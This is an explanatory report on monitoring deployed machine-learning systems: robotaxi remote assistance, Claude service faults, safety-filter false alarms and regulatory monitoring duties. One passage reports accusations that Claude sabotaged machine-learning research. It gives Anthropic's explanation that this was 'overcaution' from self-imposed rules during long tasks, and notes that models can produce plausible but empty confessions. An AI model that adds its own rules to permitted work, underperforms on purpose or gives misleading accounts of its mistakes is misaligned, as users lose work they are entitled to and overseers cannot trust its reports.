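Companies publish little data on their communication links. Markey's office asked seven of them for their average and worst-case delays. May Mobility reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 ms and a worst case of 500 ms. In a letter to Markey (2026), Waymo gives median delays of about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad, but no worst case. Waymo argues that delay matters less for its service than for remote driving, because the car keeps control and usually gets an answer within seconds. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary day, but the network delay does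 not include the time a request waits for a person.

### Old data in shared perception

Cars can also share sensor data, so one can detect a pedestrian hidden from it by a lorry. In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) used the CooperScene recordings to test how delay affects this. Each vehicle or roadside unit sends compressed features from its lidar, and the receiver combines them with its own to detect vehicles. For the model they used, the messages from three partners total 178.5 kilobytes and take 893 ms to arrive over the measured radio link, so at ten frames a second the receiver combines its current frame with data eight frames old.

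The detections were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false detections. A box counted as correct if, viewed from above, its overlap with the true box was at least 0.5 on the measure used in the runway tests. The score was 70.3 without delay and 54.4 with it. In one example, a vehicle had moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the model missed it at its new position and still placed a box at the old one. With a stricter measure and other recordings, a delay of eight frames lowered the score by 7.1 points, and a delay of just one frame lowered it by 3.8.

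Sending more data can make detection worse because larger messages take longer to arrive. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the delayed messages and added a small, fast stream of only the parts of the scene that differed most from what the receiver already had. This added about 6% to the data and recovered roughly 80% of the lost detection score. When they instead sent the parts where the model was most confident of an object, they recovered less than 5%. The model can be confident about a parked car, for example, but sending it again helps little because the old data already show it in the right place.

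The team replayed recordings with a fixed delay based on the measured average, so the experiment did not test what happens when some messages arrive much later than others. The method also requires each sender to have an exact record of what the receiver holds. The sender could calculate this without error in the replay, but on a live link it would need confirmation of which messages had arrived, and those confirmations can also be late or lost.

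### When requests arrive faster than answers

The backlog in San Francisco can be described with simple arithmetic. Suppose 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so the team clears 80 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 600/80 = 7.5 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 60 a minute, the team needs another half-hour to clear the backlog. This may be part of the reason why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. (Waymo has not published its real figures.)

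Response times give little warning of such a backlog. If requests arrive at random and answering times vary in the way that queueing theory usually assumes, the average wait for a car that has to queue is

wait = 1 / (requests cleared per minute at full capacity − requests received per minute)

For a team that can clear 80 requests a minute, this gives a wait of 3 seconds when 60 arrive each minute, 15 seconds at 76 and a full minute at 79. Because the wait is still short when most of the spare capacity has gone, the number of new requests is a better early signal. If 60 a minute is normal and the standard deviation is about 8, a minute with 100 requests is five standard deviations above normal.

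Waymo now has such an alert, which goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as without power, so that cars there need to send fewer requests. An alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension of service, though it would not have cleared the backlog by itself.

A company can staff its centre for ordinary days because most cars need help at different times. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it had about 70 remote workers on duty for more than 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same request at once, so the ordinary average is a poor guide to how many workers are needed.

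The order in which workers answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Some stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to move particular cars first. A car in front of an ambulance should also come before one in a quiet side street. If a request has waited 7.5 minutes, the car should withdraw it if it no longer needs an answer; otherwise, the worker needs a new picture of the junction. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had introduced a system for setting priorities, but it declined to say how many remote workers it has per car or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

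### Where a car should stop

A car that loses its link can continue its trip, slow down, pull over or stop where it is. The best fallback depends partly on what the link was for. If remote workers only give advice, the car can keep driving until it finds a safe place. Waymo says its cars can do this, and Aurora says its driverless trucks can pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request. If a person is steering the car remotely, the car needs to react much sooner. Tesla told Markey that its remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car travels about 1.6 metres before a 350 ms timer runs out, and stopping at once is usually sensible.

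Stopping in the lane on a fast road can cause the collision that the fallback is meant to prevent. Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 80 km/h on an expressway when the lorry swerves around a stationary robotaxi. If the driver first sees the robotaxi from 40 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react, they travel 33 metres before braking and hit it at about 72 km/h. Passengers who get out of the robotaxi to escape this danger have to walk among moving traffic.

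Pulling over is safer but harder, because the car has to change lanes and find a free space. Markey's office points out that a car may need the help it has just lost to do this. A car that asked for advice because it couldn't tell whether a junction was clear may also be unable to leave the junction. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as "level 4", the category for cars that need no human to take over.

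A fallback that is acceptable for one car can be unacceptable for a fleet. One crew can remove a single robotaxi that stops in a lane, but if a shared server fails and 100 cars stop, ten crews that each need half an hour per car will take five hours, even if traffic doesn't delay them. Redundant links help only if they don't fail for the same reason. For example, a power cut may disable the masts of two mobile networks at once.

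According to 数智研究社, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the car's own system to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance. Operators can test this in advance by disconnecting cars on a closed road and recording where each one stops. San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road.

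## Faults in Anthropic's language-model service: judging the quality of free text

A network can deliver every message on time while the content of the messages gets worse. This happened in August 2025 to Claude, a family of language models that the AI company Anthropic runs as an online service. Three faults on Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers for up to a month. Most of the bad answers were still readable text, and neither Anthropic's tests nor users' complaints showed clearly what was wrong.

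### Three faults in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces the problem to how its servers ran the models. The table gives the dates for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not stated |
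| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not stated |
| Wrong choice of words | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September | Not stated |
| | Possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Until 12 September for Opus 3 | Not stated |

The routing error began when some ordinary, short requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests with up to a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). On 29 August, a routine change in how the service spread its load sent many more short requests there. A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even if only 0.8% of requests went wrong, independently of each other, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one bad answer.

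A wrong setting on one type of server caused the corrupted output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The Opus models had this problem for 56.5 hours, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) cites.

The third fault was in the step that picks each token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then chooses at random among the likely ones. The servers stored these probabilities as 16-bit numbers but did some of the arithmetic with 32 bits. At 16 bits, 0.4012 and 0.4008 round to the same number, so two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed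 the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. According to the company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Opus 3 had the bug, but according to the postmortem it only could have had it.

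### Why the faults were hard to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and the company did not immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change. The reports contradicted one another because three faults were producing different symptoms on different servers.

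Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users described. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, the finished program can still pass. Averaging also hides a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a misrouted answer is 20 percentage points more likely to fail a test. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 points, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. Tests that bypass the service's normal routing would not detect the error.

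Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers that customers use and to check for unexpected characters before each release.

### Three more faults in 2026

Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the software around the model. The company says it could immediately rule out its servers as the cause, which it had not managed in 2025. But as in 2025, it says the early complaints looked like normal variation and its tests failed to reproduce the problem.

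On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code does by default, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had detected slightly worse results with less reasoning, but the company misjudged how much this decline mattered and accepted it for the sake of speed. Users did not accept it, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The program should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, but it deleted all but the latest reasoning at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. The deletions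 also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Counting how often this reuse failed might have revealed the fault without anyone reading a conversation.

The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. One bad result among many tests can be due to chance, but removing a line takes little effort.

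Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions and to introduce risky changes gradually. More of its staff will also use the public version of the program. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had already cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously poor code.

### Many good answers and few labels

A runway detector's box can be compared with the true box, but a request to summarise a contract has thousands of acceptable answers. Two good summaries may share few phrases, and adding or removing a single "not" can make a good summary bad. Experts may also disagree about whether leaving out a minor clause makes a summary bad. The model's token probabilities help little, because they measure how likely the wording is, not whether the summary is right. To estimate accuracy from confidence, as with the radar detectors,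 one would first need calibrated probabilities that whole answers are correct.

Complaints are a biased sample of answers. Suppose the service gives a million answers a day, of which 1% are bad, and users complain about one in 200 bad answers and one in 10,000 good ones. That makes 50 justified complaints and 99 unjustified ones a day. If the share of bad answers doubles, complaints rise from 149 to only 198. If quality stays the same but a popular post about declining quality makes everyone twice as likely to complain, complaints rise to 298.

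In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a software entrepreneur, accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research, and other users described similar experiences. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work. The company thought some reports reflected "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Anthropic had also deliberately limited some of the newest model's AI research skills, so it is hard to tell whether a weak answer is due to a mistake, overcaution or an intended limit.

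Schirano said Claude would admit to a mistake when confronted, but a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it made the mistake. A controlled comparison is better evidence. According to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), the difference in one such test shrank to 7% after Xinya Du corrected the experiment, and was not statistically significant. This result gives little support to the accusation, though it doesn't rule out a real difference.

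Privacy rules make labels even scarcer. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

### Measures that an operator can use

| Measure | Faults it could reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Misrouted requests, if every group of servers gets the prompts | Situations the prompts don't imitate, such as resuming an old session |
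| Format and language checks | Thai text in an English answer, code with syntax errors | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Refusal rate | A safety filter that blocks too much | Poor answers to requests the model accepts |
| User corrections | Forgetfulness in a long session | Errors that users don't notice |
| A second model as judge | Incomplete or irrelevant answers | Errors the judge would also make |

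Of these measures, only fixed prompts with checkable answers, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, keep the questions constant. A change in the pass rate therefore suggests a change in the service rather than in what users ask. Suppose an update lowers the pass rate from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs about 2,900 prompts per version if each version gets its own random set. Giving both versions the same prompts largely cancels out differences in difficulty, so about 600 prompts are enough if 5% change from pass to fail and 2% from fail to pass.

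The operator should also record which group of servers answered each prompt, because a small faulty group would hardly be visible in an average over all servers. If one group passes 60% of 200 prompts and another passes 80% of 200, the gap is more than four times its standard error. The operator should run the prompts through the public version of the product too, since the bug with old sessions appeared only after an hour's pause.

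Format and language checks need so little computation that they can run on every answer, without a person reading any. If unexpected Thai text normally appears in 10 of a million English answers, mostly translations, a rise to 100 is easy to see. Refusals are also easy to count, but the count depends on what people ask. User corrections include rephrasing a question, asking for a new answer and undoing Claude's edits. These signals come from ordinary use, but a person who undoes an edit may just have had a better idea.

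A model judge reads the request and the answer and marks the answer as good or bad according to written criteria. It can judge meaning, which a format check cannot, and it can mark 100,000 answers in a day. But it may give better marks to long or confident answers, and it may mark an answer as good when it contains a false statement that the judge would also make. Updating the judge can change the marks even when the answers have not changed, so the operator should keep its version fixed. The operator should also run the judge on separate servers, because a server fault could otherwise damage both the answers and the marks.

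### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can check a small random sample of the judge's marks. As Zhang and colleagues do for artificial labels, the operator can then add the average gap in that sample (people's marks minus the judge's) to the judge's average over all answers. Suppose the judge marks 4% of 100,000 answers as bad, and people check 500 of the answers at random. If the judge marked 20 of these (4%) as bad and people mark 30 (6%), the average gap is 2 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%.

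The human labels alone would also give 6% here, but the judge changes the estimate when the sample is unusual. If the 500 answers happened to include more bad ones than normal, the judge might mark 5% of them as bad and people 7%. The human labels alone would then give 7%, but the correction would still give 6%, because the judge's marks on all 100,000 answers show that the sample was worse than average.

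The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. If b is the share of checked answers on which they disagree and g is the average gap, the standard error is approximately

√( (b − g²)/n + J(1 − J)/N )

where J is the judge's overall rate, n the number of checked answers and N the number of all answers. The second term is tiny here because N is 100,000. The table gives the result for three ways in which the same totals, 20 and 30, could arise.

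| Bad answers on which judge and people agree | Disagreements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4.8% to 7.2% |
| 12 | 26 | 4.0% to 8.0% |
| 0 | 50 | 3.2% to 8.8% |

The human labels alone give an interval of 3.9% to 8.1%. A good judge therefore narrows the interval considerably, a mediocre one hardly at all, and a judge that marks the wrong answers widens it. (With so few disagreements, these intervals are rough.)

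Even the best of these intervals is too wide to detect the routing error in its early weeks. The error affected 0.8% of requests, so it could have raised the share of bad answers by at most 0.8 percentage points. Estimating the share separately for each group of servers would help, as it does with test prompts.

The correction also requires a random sample, as in the hospital audits, and privacy rules can prevent one. Suppose only 10% of conversations come from users who allow people to read them. The judge's rate is 2 points too low in that group and 5 points too low in the rest, which include more confidential business documents. The corrected estimate would be 4% + 2% = 6%, while the true share is 4% + 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.7%. Checking more conversations from the same 10% would narrow the interval but would not remove this error.

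### False alarms in safety filters

Services like Claude also use classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous subjects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answer some of the flagged requests. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously, that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm, but it doesn't show what share of the alarms were false.

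Operators can estimate the share of filter-triggering sessions that are harmless by combining a judge model's labels with a smaller set of human labels. Suppose the filters trigger in 40,000 of a million sessions, and the judge labels half of those 40,000 harmless. In a random sample of 400 of them, the judge also labels half harmless, but people label 60% harmless. The corrected estimate is 60%, or 24,000 sessions. Its margin of error is about 3 percentage points if every disagreement is over a session that the judge labels harmful and people label harmless.

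Harmful requests that the filter misses are much harder to count. If people check 500 of the 960,000 sessions that passed and find nothing harmful, the share of harmful sessions could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 5,800 sessions. The operator can check more of the sessions that nearly triggered the filter, but harmful requests that the filter scores as ordinary will still be rare in any sample small enough for people to check.

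Filters can also make the model seem worse. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself in *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its filters diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall, which implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. If a filter update diverted more of them, the score would fall without any change in Fable 5. A log of fixed test prompts should therefore include which model answered each one.

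One of Fable 5's safeguards originally weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include about three affected ones, but an AI researcher might have met the safeguard often and could not have distinguished it from a fault. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. In an announcement that Willison quotes, the company said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give software using the service a reason for each refusal. Customers who monitor their own applications can then count these refusals separately from bad answers.

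The company also warned that false alarms might increase as it adapted its filters to new threats. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that an August update cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, though the filter still covers fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic says it started with a very broad filter so that it could release the model sooner. The 85% is not a measured false-alarm rate, because an update can remove correct blocks along with false ones, and the company may have changed which requests it wants to block.

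The number of blocks can also change without an update. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology and the filter blocks half of them, or 1% of all sessions. If a disease outbreak raises the share of biology sessions to 6%, the filter will block 3% of all sessions even though it hasn't changed. The operator can distinguish this drift from a change in the filter by running the filter on a fixed set of requests that people have labelled as harmless or harmful. If only the traffic has changed, the filter's decisions on that set will stay the same. But the set can't show how the filter handles questions about a disease that was unknown when the set was written. To check those, the operator needs new labels for current sessions, both blocked and passed.

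## What regulators require operators to monitor

Most regulation of machine-learning systems is less specific than New York's contract with ShotSpotter, which sets a performance target of 90%, gives the formula for calculating the result and makes the company pay if it falls short. The EU's AI Act, European aviation guidance, US medical-device policy and a new UN regulation on driverless vehicles all call for companies to monitor their systems in use. But they largely leave the companies to decide what to measure, how many cases to check and how bad a result must be before they act. Much of this regulation is not yet in force.

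### Which rules are binding, and from when

The AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

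The postponement covers the rules on logging, accuracy and deployers (the organisations that use a system). It does not mention Article 72, on monitoring after release, or Article 73, on serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats both articles as applying to systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

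It is unclear what, if anything, a company would have to monitor in the meantime, because the postponed rules include those that decide which systems are high-risk and the accuracy requirements that Article 72 tells companies to check. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

That exemption can last for years. A company that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling it, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company whose machine-learning model has drifted might put off a repair if it would end the exemption. The amending law does not settle whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change of design.

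The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt its requirements. For machinery, the European Commission must write rules that reflect Articles 72 and 73. For aviation, the amendment refers only to the part of the Act that contains the logging and accuracy requirements, so the duties on monitoring after release and on incidents do not carry over. Aviation has its own law on reporting safety incidents.

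EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed detailed but non-binding specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07. In July 2026, the EU increased the number of aviation rules that must take the AI Act's requirements into account, which gives EASA more legal support for such specifications. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning has even less authority because, according to its foreword, it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But EASA may refer to the paper when it considers a particular aircraft system, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting approval.

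The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN regulations adopted in June usually enter into force the following January, and only in countries that apply them. The United States and China do not belong to the agreement behind these regulations, so No. 185 would not have bound Waymo in San Francisco or Baidu in Wuhan. The forum also established a parallel global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Both countries take part in the system for such regulations, but each would still have to write its own national rules.

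In the United States, federal law requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has added non-binding guidance on how makers can plan changes to their models in advance. In September 2025 it asked the public for evidence on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures to choose and what should trigger a response, but this request created no duties. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026.

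### Who must monitor, and what

The AI Act divides monitoring between the deployer and the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. When a hospital buys a sepsis model, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the provider. A hospital that builds its own model, as UCSD did, would be both.

The provider has to build the system so that it records events automatically. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the purposes of these logs, such as identifying risks and helping with later monitoring, but it lists required contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

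High-risk systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider chooses the accuracy measures and states them, with the levels achieved, in the instructions for use. The article also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its future inputs, but only if the system continues to learn after release. The rule therefore does not cover a fixed sepsis model, even though the model's alerts can change the labels the hospital later uses to judge it.

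The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for monitoring and, to the extent that they control the input data, to keep them "relevant and sufficiently representative". This comes close to requiring a drift test, but it sets no limit on how much the data may change. When the average age of patients at Massachusetts General fell by about a year, nobody could have used this wording to decide whether the data were still representative.

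Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. But if a log contains only the model's scores and the X-rays are deleted after 30 days, as happened on the monitoring platform at one NHS trust, nobody can later check whether the scores were right.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider must write a plan for it. The law originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. The amended version, shown in the European Commission's *Article 72*, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, which the amending law describes as voluntary.

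A provider can meet these duties with monthly or yearly statistics. EASA's guidance is closer to the runway monitors because it covers checks on operating conditions, inputs and outputs while the system is working. One of the concept paper's example systems is a camera-based landing aid.

The UN regulation places most duties on the vehicle's manufacturer. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and continuously monitor and report its performance on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a leader of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these processes than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

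The drafting group has already listed gaps in the first version of the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. That version does not deal with remote assistance or connectivity, which were central to the San Francisco stoppage and possibly to the one in Wuhan. The group also lists monitoring and reporting among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning that will need refinement.

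### Reporting deadlines and what follows an alarm

The deadlines in the table all start when a company learns of a harmful or dangerous event, not when a monitor detects drift.

| Law | Event | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of the law | 2 days |
| US medical-device law | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one | 30 days |
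| | Event that needs urgent action to protect the public | 5 working days |
| EU aviation law | Reportable safety event | 72 hours |

Because the AI Act's deadline depends on when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors poorly may report an incident late and still meet the deadline. Tesla's difficulty in identifying its own crashes shows how this could happen. It can also be uncertain whether a model caused an injury. If a septic patient dies after the model gave no alert, a doctor might have missed the infection anyway. Article 73 partly allows for this uncertainty by requiring a report once a causal link is reasonably likely.

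For medical devices, the AI Act limits serious-incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Companies report injuries and deaths under medical-device law instead. This prevents duplicate reports but creates two sets of records about the same model.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first, and takes over the reporting if it cannot reach the provider. Under the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, a provider would count as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

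After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Rolling back a faulty update could hide the cause unless the provider keeps a copy of the faulty version and its logs. The authorities then have seven days to take measures.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk. The article does not specify whether a drift alarm is reason enough. If a hospital suspended its sepsis model after every drift alarm, it would often be reacting to harmless changes, and each suspension could lead to deaths if the model's alerts save lives, as the UCSD study suggests. But waiting for proof of harm might leave a failing model in use for months.

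In the US, a maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Since 2022, the law has allowed the maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan" instead. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can respond to drift that monitoring detects by retraining the model within the plan's limits, without another review. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification".

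### Three monitoring plans for one device

Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Before release, the model detected 90% of them and correctly cleared 95% of the other X-rays. Fifty hospitals together use it on 10,000 X-rays a month, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. A software update to a popular scanner then lowers the model's overall detection rate to 70%, so it misses 60 collapsed lungs a month instead of 20.

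The company might have chosen any of three monitoring plans.

| Plan | What the company measures each month | Alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy on 1,000 random X-rays | Below 93% | About 2% |
| B | Sensitivity on 30 confirmed collapsed lungs | Below 60% | About 8% |
| C | Sensitivity on 200 confirmed collapsed lungs | Below 85% | Almost 100% |

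Plan A would take more than four years on average to raise an alarm, because collapsed lungs are rare and the fault lowers overall accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.5%. During that time, the company could truthfully state an accuracy of 94% in its instructions. Plan B uses a better measure, but with so few cases and such a low limit, it still takes about a year on average to raise an alarm. In that year, the model misses some 470 additional collapsed lungs.

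Plan C almost certainly detects the fault in the first month, and it would raise a false alarm in only about 1% of normal months. It is also the most expensive plan, because finding 200 collapsed lungs requires correct answers for all 10,000 X-rays. Radiologists read those X-rays anyway, but the company would need access to their reports from 50 hospitals. Software that extracts findings from the reports also makes mistakes.

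All three plans collect, document and analyse performance data, and the wording of Article 72 does not clearly rule out A or B. An inspector could argue that A and B do not let the company judge whether the system's accuracy is still appropriate, but the law sets no number for the inspector to cite. A plan that tested only the images for drift would be harder to defend, because the article calls for data on performance.

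Reports of serious incidents may not reveal the 40 additional misses a month. That is less than one per hospital on average, so each hospital may attribute a miss to chance.

### Should the rules set the numbers?

The argument for leaving the choice to companies is that a number that suits one system can be wrong for another. Hospitals using the same Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds. A fixed rule could also keep a poor method in use. If a regulator had adopted the banks' limit for the population stability index, small clinics could have had frequent false alarms. One reason the European Parliament and Council give for dropping the binding template is that each provider can then adapt monitoring to its own organisation.

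The main argument against this freedom is that companies have an incentive to choose measures that make their products look good. SoundThinking's accuracy figure, which leaves out errors that nobody reports, is an example. Buyers also cannot compare two products if one company reports accuracy and the other reports sensitivity. A small hospital may not have a statistician who would notice the problem with plan A.

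Vague rules are also hard to enforce. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no items from those that need judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the system's use. An auditor can therefore easily confirm that an alarm exists, but needs expertise to decide whether it would ever go off. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds a gap between the Act's legal terms and those of machine-learning research, which technical standards could help to close. Harvey adds that monitoring duties will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds them.

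A regulator could let the company choose the measure but require it to state how well its monitor works. For the X-ray model, the company would have to state the smallest fall in sensitivity it considers dangerous, the chance of detecting such a fall within three months, and the expected number of false alarms a year. Plans A and B would then look inadequate before any patient was harmed. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar figures on its camera monitor, but only after nine crashes. The Commission could ask for these figures in its template, although companies would not have to use it.
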